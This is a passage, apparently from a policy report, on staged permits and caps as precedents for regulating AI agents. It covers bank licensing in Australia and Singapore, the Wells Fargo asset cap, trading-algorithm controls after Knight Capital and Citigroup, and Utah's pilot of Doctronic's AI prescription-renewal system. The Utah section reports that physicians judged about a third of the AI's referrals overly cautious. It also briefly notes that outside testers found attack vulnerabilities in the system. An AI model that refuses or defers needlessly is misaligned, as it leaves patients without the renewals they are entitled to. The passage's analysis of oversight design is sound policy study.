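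Xinja moved from a restricted to a full licence without ever having made a loan. The restricted stage had not tested whether it could earn money, and it turned out that it could not. In August 2021 APRA addressed this by requiring new banks to complete a limited launch of both a deposit product and an income-generating product before getting a full licence. It also asked them for more advanced plans for an orderly exit. Xinja was probably not the only reason for the change, since APRA (2021) says its review began on 10 August 2020, four months before Xinja's announcement.

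#### Why Australia gave up the restricted licence

The tougher test did not revive the scheme. APRA's July 2025 discussion paper, *Improving the licensing framework for authorised deposit-taking institutions*, counts seven restricted licences since 2018. Five holders had obtained a full licence, and two of those had since left banking. Volt, which had also moved from a restricted licence to a full one, collapsed after it failed to complete a A$200 million fundraising round. Broker Daily's *RADI program to be scrapped* reported that in1bank also handed back its licence in May 2026, although APRA had earlier allowed it more than the usual two years because of the pandemic.

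The restricted start may not have caused these exits. Of the twelve other new banks that obtained full licences directly in the same period, four had left by July 2025, compared with two of the five that started under restrictions. These numbers are too small to tell the routes apart, and the direct group presumably included well-funded companies that would have done better anyway.

The clearest problem was money. APRA found that banks had trouble raising capital even after they reached their milestones, and that building a bank in phases used up a lot of it. In the consultation for APRA's *A more efficient and transparent bank licensing framework* (2026), former holders said they had struggled to keep enough capital for two years, and suggested a shorter process. Deposits of A$2 million, lent at a margin of 3%, would earn A$60,000 a year, barely enough for one salary. A restricted bank could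 also lend its shareholders' money, but it was already paying for much of the staff and technology of a full bank.

The Australian Finance Industry Association wanted the opposite remedy, asking APRA to keep the restricted licence, extend it beyond two years and let banks add products and capital in stages (AFIA, 2025). More time under the same cap would only have prolonged the losses, but phased growth might have helped because banks could have earned more as they proved themselves.

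APRA instead chose a single licensing route. Its *Licensing for authorised deposit-taking institutions* records the release of the new framework on 10 November 2026. Under the version APRA consulted on in May, applicants have 12 months to meet one set of criteria and must support themselves until they do. The proposals dropped the cap but kept the requirement for a credible and solvent exit.

### Singapore: a cap that rises

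MAS accepted only applicants with an existing technology or online retail business. Grab, a ride and delivery app, owns GXS Bank with the telephone company Singtel, and Sea, which runs the shopping site Shopee, owns MariBank. At entry, a bank could accept deposits only from a small group such as staff and business partners, and could offer only simple loans and investments. The S$75,000 cap per person matched the deposit insurance limit at the time, which has since risen to S$100,000, according to MariBank's *Updates to General Personal Banking Terms and Conditions* (2025).

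Required capital rises with the cap, from S$15 million at entry to S$1.5 billion for a full bank with no deposit limit. Tan explains in *Overview of Digital Bank Regulation in Singapore* that MAS studies a bank's plans before it opens, then checks whether its controls work on a limited number of real transactions. As volumes grow, MAS concentrates on whether the bank's operations can cope with the scale. A check of this kind might have found the weakness in Waymo's remote confirmations before the San Francisco power cut exposed it.

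MAS published the factors it uses in its decisions but not how well a bank must do on each. The factors include loan quality, compliance record, service to neglected groups of customers, and profit. There is no deadline either, though Withers' *The evolution of banks in Singapore* reports that MAS generally expects full status within three to five years.

The entry cap limited GXS's growth. GXS told reporters that it had come close to the limit "within months" of launching its savings account and that its waiting list kept growing, The Edge Singapore reported. It accepted at most S$5,000 per person, so 10,000 savers depositing the maximum would have filled the cap. In July 2023 both banks raised their limit per customer to S$75,000, which Bloomberg took as a sign that MAS had raised the total cap. GXS later held about S$1.2 billion from some 250,000 customers, according to an article on Magzter.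 Trust Bank, which is backed by Standard Chartered and never had the cap, had passed S$1 billion in deposits nine months after its launch.

Neither GXS nor MariBank has shown that it can make money. GXS lost S$208 million in 2025 and MariBank lost S$55.6 million, according to Ang (2026) in *Sea’s MariBank wants to export its Singapore digital banking playbook*. Each had to present a credible path to profit within five years of launch. Sea added S$75 million to MariBank in January 2026, the kind of support that Xinja and Volt could not find. The Singaporean banks have therefore survived partly because of their owners and partly because of the design of the licence.

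### An expiry date and an exit plan

A starting cap with no expiry date can become a permanent set of lighter rules. APRA said it set its two-year limit partly to be fair to competitors, because restricted banks had concessions that other banks did not. An expiry date also forces the regulator to decide whether to lift the cap. Singapore has managed without one, but its banks have wealthy parent companies. A small company without such support is likely to run out of money during an open-ended trial.

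A regulator should set the length of a trial by working out how much operation it needs to see and how long that will take under the cap. Australian banks spent a great deal during two years of taking deposits from friends and relatives, which produced little evidence about how they would perform in the open market. Suppose an AI agent's permit allows 1,000 tasks a day and expires after 90 days. Even if the agent never failed, the trial could only show that its failure rate was below about 33 per million, which may be weaker evidence than the regulator needs.

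Xinja's closure is a strong argument for the exit plan and for keeping it up to date. The bank closed at a size that had not been tested during its restricted stage. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects growing banks as well as new ones to prepare for a solvent exit. An equivalent plan for an agent that pays a company's bills would cover who completes unfinished payments, and would need money set aside for the handover.

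### Wells Fargo's asset cap

For years Wells Fargo gave its branch staff sales targets that many could meet only by opening accounts customers had not asked for. The bank later estimated that up to 3.5 million accounts might have been unauthorised. Regulators and the city of Los Angeles imposed $185 million in penalties in September 2016. Other abuses emerged afterwards, including charging people with car loans for insurance they did not need.

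On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. The bank could still take deposits and make loans, as long as its average assets over two quarters stayed under the limit. It had 60 days to submit plans to improve the board's oversight of managers and to strengthen the bank's control of compliance and operational risks. It also agreed to replace four directors during the year.

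Before the cap could be removed, the Federal Reserve had to approve the plans, the bank had to carry them out, and then an independent reviewer acceptable to the Federal Reserve had to examine the results. After the removal, a second outside review would check whether the improvements had lasted.

The cap did not limit the activity that had harmed customers. An unwanted account with a few dollars in it adds almost nothing to a bank's assets, so staff could have opened millions more without coming near the limit. The cap worked as a penalty that, unlike a fine, cost the bank more the longer the repairs took. Regulators could hardly suspend a bank that served about one in three American households.

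#### Why it took seven years

Under the order, the first outside review was expected by 30 September 2018, less than eight months after the order took effect. The cap lasted 88 months.

Much of the delay was the bank's fault. *The Real Wells Fargo*, a March 2020 report by the Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee, concluded that the board had let managers repeatedly send regulators deficient plans. Chief executive Tim Sloan, who had spent three decades at the bank, left in March 2019. Charles Scharf, an outsider, took over as chief executive that October and replaced most of the senior team.

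The repair was also large. Wells Fargo had long let its divisions manage their own risks, and it now had to build central controls while answering separate orders from other regulators. The outside reviewer could judge the controls only once they were running. According to press reports, the bank sent its review to the Federal Reserve in 2024. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on 3 June 2025 but left the rest of the order in force then.

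#### Did the cap change the bank?

Scharf has said that the bank added about 10,000 people to risk and control work and spends about $2.5 billion a year more on it than in 2018. By the time the cap was lifted, regulators had closed about a dozen other orders against the bank.

It is harder to credit the cap with all of this. Progress was poor for the first two years of the cap and sped up under new managers. The cap may have helped bring in those managers, because investors could see what it was costing the bank, but the bank was also under pressure from fines, lawsuits and Congress. No similar bank went through the same scandal without a cap, so there is nothing to compare this case with.

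The cap also did not prevent further trouble. In December 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion over mishandled car loans, mortgages and deposit accounts, though much of that conduct was old. In September 2024 another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, found weaknesses in its controls against money laundering. The cap seems to have kept attention on the repair for years longer than a fine would have, but to have done little to make the repair start sooner.

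The cost to the bank was large. Between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, JPMorgan Chase's assets grew from about $2.5 trillion to $4.0 trillion and Bank of America's from $2.3 trillion to $3.3 trillion, while Wells Fargo's stayed just above $1.9 trillion. If Wells Fargo had kept pace with Bank of America, it would have had roughly $850 billion more in assets. At a typical profit of 1% of assets, that is about $8.5 billion in lost profit a year by the end of 2024. This estimate may be too high, because a bank with such poor controls might not have grown so fast, but even half of it exceeds the $3 billion that Wells Fargo paid in 2020 to settle the federal criminal and civil cases over its sales practices.

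The cap also did customers some harm, most visibly in April 2020, when the government asked banks to make emergency loans to small firms. Wells Fargo said it would lend only $10 billion because of the cap, and would reserve the money for charities and the smallest businesses. Within days the Federal Reserve stopped counting the emergency loans toward the cap, on condition that the bank gave up the profits from them. The bank also turned away some large corporate deposits that year to stay under the limit. Those companies could easily go elsewhere, but a small firm that needed a loan that week depended more on its own bank.

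#### A test for removal

The order named the plans and reviews needed to lift the cap but was vague about the results required. The improvements had to satisfy the Federal Reserve, which did not publish a measure of success, the plans or the review. In early 2019 Sloan told investors to expect the cap to last until the end of that year, but it lasted more than five years longer. California's DMV was similarly vague about the results it required when it restricted Waymo's freeway driving in 2026.

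A vague test for lifting a cap can have a purpose, because a bank could meet a numerical one dishonestly, as Wells Fargo's staff did with the numerical targets that led to its scandal. The Federal Reserve could have reduced this danger by publishing a few measures, such as the share of known control failures the bank had fixed on time, and letting the outside reviewer choose which cases to check. It would still have needed to use judgement, but the bank, its customers and Congress could have followed the bank's progress.

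The cap was also the same for a bank that had completed half the repairs as for one that had not started, which may be one reason the early deadline had so little force. The Federal Reserve could have allowed growth of, say, 2% a year once it had approved the plans, and more after the first successful outside review. It had shown in 2020 that it could adjust the cap within days.

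## Trading algorithms: order limits and stop controls for software

The Federal Reserve measured Wells Fargo's assets as an average over two quarters, but trading software can build up billions of dollars in unwanted shares within an hour. American and European regulators therefore require firms to check each order before it reaches an exchange. Because these checks apply to software that acts on its own, they are the closest precedent outside AI for regulating AI agents.

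### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its order-routing software mistakenly traded some 397 million shares in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

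The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg from trading once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to open. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched it on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check. When the programme opened on 1 August, seven servers worked properly, but on the eighth the setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked. The router turned 212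 customer orders into four million trades, about 1,500 a second.

Knight had installed the code in stages from 27 July, a few servers at a time. But the exchange's programme did not open until 1 August, so the staged release probably involved no live orders that would have exposed the fault. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg there too.

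The SEC found several controls missing:

- The router did not compare the orders it sent out with the orders it had received.
- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic block enforced it.
- The firm had no overall capital limit that would stop new orders. Staff watched positions on a screen that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.
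- Engineers had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions in 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million per second. If the $2 million limit had been enforced automatically, it would have blocked further orders within about a second. That limit may have been too tight for normal business, but even a $200 million limit would have taken effect in about 80 seconds. With the higher limit, Knight would have lost about $14 million, assuming losses grew in proportion to the positions.

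Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. SEC (2013) described the case as the agency's first enforcement action under its market access rule. The penalty was under 3% of Knight's trading loss. The accident also harmed other investors, some of whom bought or sold at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

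### The American rule

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) created Rule 15c3-5, the rule that Knight broke. Only certain firms can send orders directly to an exchange, and many let customers such as hedge funds trade under their identification codes. Some customers' orders went straight to the exchange without any check by the broker, known as "naked" access. By one estimate, this accounted for 38% of American trading volume. The SEC calculated that a faulty algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place $720 million of orders in two minutes.

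Under the rule, a broker must have controls that do the following before an order reaches the market:

1. Block any order that would exceed "appropriate pre-set credit or capital thresholds", both for the customer and for the broker as a whole.
2. Reject orders that exceed "appropriate price or size parameters" or that look like duplicates.
3. Block orders that break other trading rules, including orders in securities the customer may not trade, and keep unauthorised people out of the trading system.

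Surveillance staff must also receive a report of each completed trade immediately. Paragraph (d) puts the controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so the broker cannot rely on a hedge fund to check its own orders. The broker may assign some of the legal checks to a customer that is also a registered broker, but remains responsible for them. Each year the broker must review the controls, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

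The rule ended naked access and the speed advantage that came with it. Small brokers complained that it would hurt their business, but the SEC decided that avoiding disorderly markets mattered more.

Each broker, not the SEC, sets the limits, and the word "appropriate" gives it a great deal of discretion. The rule also relies on each broker to find the gaps in its controls. The rule had been fully in force for eight months when Knight failed. Knight had reviewed its controls by listing the ones it had and confirming that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. After losing nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market, Knight had fixed only that particular problem.

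### The European rules

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers trading algorithms from testing to shutdown. Britain kept the rules after it left the EU.

| Article | What a trading firm must do |
|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | Test the algorithm away from live trading to ensure that it "does not behave in an unintended manner", and have a designated person approve its release |
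| 8 | "Set predefined limits" before release on the number of instruments traded, the price, value and number of orders, the positions held and the number of trading venues |
| 12 | Be able to "cancel immediately, as an emergency measure" any or all orders that have not yet traded |
| 15 | Block orders outside set prices, values and volumes, limit the number of messages, and disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person restarts it |
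| 16 | Have both the trader and an independent risk team monitor trading live, with alerts "within five seconds after the relevant event" |
| 20 | Pass every client's orders through controls that only the firm providing market access can change |

Article 8 comes closest to a capped permit, since it requires limits on how much a new algorithm may do and where. The preamble calls for "cautious limits" even if the algorithm has already worked well on another exchange. London and Danks similarly propose that a driverless vehicle should face a new review when it enters new territory. But the firm sets the limits and decides when to raise them, so in effect it issues the permit to its own software. The regulation does not require the firm to state in advance what evidence would justify raising the limits. Supervisors could ask for this without adding much work, because the firm already has to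 document how it approves its algorithms.

Limits on the new algorithm alone might not have prevented Knight's losses, because the faulty orders came from old code that nobody expected to run. The limits need to apply at the point where orders leave the firm, whichever program created them.

The stop control in Article 12 cancels only unexecuted orders, so it would have stopped Knight's losses from growing but left the firm with the shares it had already bought. Article 16's alerts have a similar weakness. In the five seconds allowed for an alert, Knight was adding about $12 million in positions, and somebody would still have had to read the alert and respond.

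### One order through the checks

The numbers in this example are invented. A fund uses a broker's connection to trade with a new algorithm, which decides to buy 10,000 shares at $50.20 when the market price is $50. The broker's system runs these checks in a fraction of a second:

| Check | Limit | This order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted shares | 10 named companies | One of the 10 | Pass |
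| Price | Within 5% of the market | 0.4% above | Pass |
| Order value | $1 million | $502,000 | Pass |
| Orders per second | 100 | 3 | Pass |
| Fund's total exposure | $20 million | $19.2 million before, $19.7 million after | Pass |

The broker forwards the order to the exchange. If a fault then makes the algorithm send the same order again, the duplicate check should catch it. If it does not, the second order would take the fund's exposure to $20.2 million, so the broker rejects it and every copy that follows.

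This works only if the broker counts an order as soon as it sends it, as Article 15 requires. Knight did not count orders toward its position limits until they had traded. If this broker did the same and learned of each trade a tenth of a second later, the algorithm could send ten orders worth $5 million before the first one counted.

An algorithm that buys overpriced shares in modest amounts will pass every check until it reaches the exposure limit, because the checks do not test whether a purchase is sensible. Orders that are harmless individually may also add up to market manipulation, so Article 13 requires separate surveillance of trading patterns, with alerts that may arrive the next day.

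### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed that figure into the field for the number of units instead of the value field. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. Britain's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reported in its *Final Notice* (2024) how much each control stopped. The last row of the table is calculated by subtraction from the FCA's figures.

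| Control | Approximate value stopped | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks in the order-entry system | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Blocks on entry to the trading system | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | $26 billion |
| The trader's cancellation after 14 minutes | $25 billion | $1.4 billion, already sold |

The controls and the cancellation together stopped more than 99% of the order, but the $1.4 billion that got through was about 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

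The trader had seen a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were soft blocks, which a trader can override, and the trader overrode them all. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), the London desk had no hard block, one that a trader cannot override, on the total value of an order. The equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013.

In London, Citigroup had a hard block of $2 billion on each company's shares, so an order covering 349 companies could total up to $698 billion. Citigroup later cut the limit to $250 million, which would still allow about $87 billion across the same shares. Limits on the parts of an order therefore cannot replace a limit on its total value.

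The staff monitoring trading did not stop the order either. One team did not escalate 284 alerts. Another used a system that filtered out most of them, and it emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. Citigroup's trading algorithm limited the damage by spreading the sales over the day, so most of the order was still unsold when the trader noticed. Knight's orders were filled almost immediately, which left little to cancel.

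The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. The barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024) reported that the PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the bank's trading controls since 2018. A temporary cut in the desk's limits, like the fleet cuts California's DMV can now impose on a robotaxi company, might have prompted the bank to install the missing block sooner.

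### What supervisors have found

Accidents are a biased sample of how well controls work, because the public rarely hears about an order that a control blocked. Reviews of many firms help correct for this. In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found that all had adequate checks before trading. The firms released new algorithms slowly, starting with small pilot trades that they studied closely. Many placed the checks at the point where orders leave the firm.

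The FCA also found outdated policies, limited testing at some firms and compliance staff who did not fully understand the controls. Firms that bought algorithms from outside suppliers relied on the suppliers' simulation tests. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required two of the firms to formally attest to their progress. The review drew on the firms' self-assessments, documents and meetings, so it is better evidence that the controls exist than that they would work in a crisis.

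The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinated a similar review across the EU in 2024, after a 2022 crash in Nordic share prices, apparently the one that coincided with Citigroup's error. Most firms had built the checks into their trading, but ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) describes their practices as often divergent and "not always robust". The briefing, which is not binding, asks firms to catch software stuck in a loop by comparing the combined size of the small orders split from an original order with the size of that order, a check that would have stopped Power Peg.

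Smaller lapses also lead to penalties. Nasdaq Texas fined the broker TD Securities (USA) $85,000, partly because the firm had no proper system until July 2025 for reviewing traders' overrides of soft blocks, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* reports that the firm also let some orders stray up to 5% from the market price, although the exchange's guideline for an obvious error was 3%. Firms that set their own limits can set them too loosely.

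#### Trading software that uses AI

The European rules do not mention AI, but ESMA applies them to it. The rules apply whenever a computer chooses the price, timing or quantity of an order, even if a person approves the order before it goes out. Otherwise a firm could avoid the rules by having an employee approve every order. Retraining a machine-learning component is a reason to consider new tests, and firms must watch for small adjustments that add up to a substantial change. California's rules for driverless cars, by contrast, let companies install most software updates without a new review.

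AI makes trading algorithms harder to test, because a model may behave differently after retraining or in new market conditions, but order limits work much the same way. A $1 million limit blocks a $5 million order whether a neural network or a simple formula generated it. Firms should therefore rely more on limits outside the algorithm when the algorithm is harder to test.

### Why the limits are enforceable

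An exchange accepts orders only from its members, and each order carries a member's identification code. The member is legally responsible for all activity under that code, including its customers' trades. The SEC calls brokers "gatekeepers to the financial markets". A gatekeeper here is a firm that every action must pass through and that can refuse an action before it takes effect. A broker's system can reject an order that would break a limit, whereas a bank could exceed its deposit limit and report the breach later.

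This arrangement limits the number of firms regulators must supervise to a manageable level. In the 2010 rule, the SEC counted 1,095 brokers that belonged to an exchange and about 200 more with access to other trading systems. It did not have to find every hedge fund or inspect every algorithm. The European rules also require access providers to identify each client, check it before granting access, reassess it every year and be able to cut off its access.

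Brokers have good reasons to enforce order limits carefully, since they can lose their own money as well as face a fine. Orders are also easy to check because each one lists the share, price and quantity in a standard form, so software can compare it with a limit almost instantly. Many AI agent actions, such as sending an email or changing a program, have no comparable number to check.

The system is weaker when the gatekeeper also causes the fault, as Knight did. A broker has some distance from its customer's algorithm, but a firm that trades through its own connection has to check its own orders. Europe's requirement for an independent risk team partly addresses this, though Citigroup's separate monitoring team did not help in time.

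Each gatekeeper also sees only the orders that pass through it. If twenty brokers use the same supplier's algorithm and it fails, each could stay within its own limits while their combined orders overwhelm the market. Exchange circuit breakers, which interrupt trading when prices move too sharply, can act on the combined effect. But they respond only after prices have moved, so they limit a shared failure without preventing it.

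## Utah's permit for AI prescription renewals

When Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions, it had doctors review the system's first decisions, because an automatic limit like a broker's can't determine whether a patient should keep taking a heart drug. The state planned to let the system act alone after a set number of these decisions. The system belongs to Doctronic, a health technology company that has run a medical chatbot since 2023. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), officials called this the first state-approved programme in the country to give an AI system a legal part in such decisions.

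### The law behind the agreement

The Utah State Legislature (2024) created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the Department of Commerce. The office can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement". H.B. 320 (Utah State Legislature, 2026) defines this as an agreement that lets a company use AI despite a law or rule that might impede that use. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field must also sign. For medicine, this is the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses doctors.

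Doctronic and the two agencies signed a 12-month agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025. The programme launched in December, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*, and the state announced it on 6 January 2026. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the Division will not enforce certain rules, mainly those against unlicensed practice, when the system renews a prescription within the agreed terms.

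The Division also agreed not to discipline a physician whose only role is to be the named prescriber on these renewals and who has no direct contact with patients, though injured patients can still sue. This clause is hard to reconcile with the office's FAQ, which says licensing standards for the physicians in its pilots are "untouched".

### How a renewal works

The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system then checks Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy dispensing records, for a more recent prescription. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If a renewal looks appropriate, the system sends the pharmacy an order for 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It may not start a new drug or change a dose.

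The system must refer a case to a Utah-licensed physician if the information conflicts or the case falls outside clinical guidelines. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that an order came from an AI system and can send it to a Doctronic physician. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, and excludes controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that the list also leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last claim is doubtful, because the list includes metformin, for diabetes, and levothyroxine, for thyroid disease, and the same memo describes kidney tests for metformin patients and thyroid tests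 as useful information in a full health record.

### From full review to sampling

The agreement sets three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | A sample of 5–10% each month |

The office has since changed the first threshold. According to its FAQ, the whole pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions. Now each group of medications advances to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval. This is a clear improvement, because if patients had requested all 192 drugs equally often, the first 250 renewals would have included only six or seven for the five drugs listed as blood thinners.

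The agreement does not cap the number of patients. Physicians' time limits growth while they review every case, but in phase three the service could grow as fast as demand. The numbers in Utah's agreement are therefore thresholds for moving to lighter supervision, and the drug list sets the operating limits.

The agreement also sets no required value for any of the three measures it names for phase one: how many requests the system approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the order reaches the pharmacy. According to the FAQ, however, a tool ordinarily has to meet a numerical agreement rate before it advances. The thresholds of 250 and 1,000 come from Doctronic's own proposal, which the state attached to the agreement.

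### Reporting, insurance and ending the permit

Doctronic must report monthly on renewals granted and refused, complaints, and physicians' agreement rates, and include a sample of cases. It must also report any patient harm it learns of, but the agreement sets no deadline for doing so.

The signed agreement has no insurance clause and requires only adequate financial resources. The FAQ now states that participants must insure against malpractice involving AI or cover the risk themselves. Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) reports that Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. In the same article, Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, noted that courts have not yet decided whether the company would bear the responsibility a prescribing doctor normally does.

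Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May 2026 memo, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims over renewals. The office now tells patients in its FAQ that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

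The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and the agreement doesn't provide for a hearing. California's DMV must offer a robotaxi company a hearing when it suspends a permit, whereas Utah would only be withdrawing its promise not to enforce certain rules. The office's director can also impose a narrower restriction, such as removing a drug, by changing the safety protocol in writing.

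The first term ended in October 2026. The agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, while the FAQ allows up to two extensions. The office describes any continuation as a new decision, but its FAQ does not list such a decision for Doctronic.

### The first results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, which Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarised. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed 91% of the time. When they did not, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The system referred the other 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

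Doctronic's own physicians reviewed a small sample, and the office has started an independent review. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, the office's slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agree with the system as often as they agree with one another. That is a fair comparison for judgement calls, since doctors often differ about when to ask for more information.

The 97% figure is generous because it counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it. Neither physician approved about 3% of renewals. If that rate held in phase three and the system issued 1,000 renewals a month, about 30 would be doubtful, and reviewers who sampled 5–10% would see two or three of them. Doubtful renewals are not necessarily dangerous. Three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety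 incidents, and Doctronic had rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at most.

The pilot was still in phase one in August 2026. Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic would check only 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires physicians to review every case in that phase.

### Objections from doctors

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. They had learned of it only after it launched. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

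The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argued that physicians were reviewing every renewal and that the office could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told News From The States that the company was following the process as designed. These answers justify continuing phase one, but the board's objection applies mainly to what comes after it. The American College of Physicians made this point in June, writing that agreement with reviewers does not by itself prove that the system is safe to use independently.

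Critics also questioned who was supervising the programme. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that none of the five AI specialists overseeing it was a doctor. The state replied to the board that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the office.

The most substantial medical objection is that the system has incomplete information about patients. The office conceded in its memo that a dispensing record omits laboratory results, blood pressure trends and notes from recent visits, and that these matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers. A critic quoted in Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but Doctronic's system cannot.

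The office still decided against requiring a full health record. It estimated that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and noted that other prescribers often work without full records and that Utah pharmacists can already issue emergency refills. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, and document the reason if they decline both. The pharmacist comparison is weak because an emergency refill covers a patient until a doctor can decide, whereas Doctronic's system makes the decision itself.

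In response to concerns from members of the medical and pharmacy boards, the office removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the drug list. Flecainide had passed the state's expert review before launch. The office also removed butalbital, a headache drug ingredient. It proposed questions about bleeding and a physician visit at about 90 days for patients taking any of three blood thinners, and a ban on automatic renewal of short steroid courses.

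### Security and federal law

Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office responded that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. The hard stops are the stronger argument because they work whatever a user types. The argument about typical users does not address deliberate attacks.

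Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) whether a prescribing system is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must review it before use. She was discussing a newer Utah pilot, but the question applies to Doctronic too. The office says its agreements leave the FDA's authority intact. The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that the FDA had signalled it does not plan to intervene. The pilot can therefore continue, but the legal question remains unsettled and future FDA leaders could take another view.

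### Newer pilots with stricter conditions

After Doctronic, Utah added Legion Health, whose system renews prescriptions for non-controlled psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants. In October 2026 the state added August AI for prescription refills, Expect Fitness for pelvic floor therapy and Nolla Health for acne. It also announced outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). By then it had about 40 more proposals to assess.

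Nolla's system can issue first prescriptions, but only for topical acne treatments. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews prescriptions daily for the next 500. For pilots of this kind, the office's FAQ requires at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed hard stops before supervision eases. A severe adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full physician review. This automatic restriction is the most useful addition because nobody has to decide under pressure how to respond.

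Doctronic's results show why a pass mark needs a precise definition. With a 95% pass mark, Doctronic would fail if only the first physician's judgement counted, but pass if a second physician's approval also counted.

### A medical licence for AI

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in a 2025 article that regulators should require a licence and supervision for medical AI, as they do for human clinicians. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel developed a similar plan in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, published in April 2026. Bergman described the plan's steps in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the university.

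| | Utah's agreement with Doctronic | Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel's licence |
|---|---|---|
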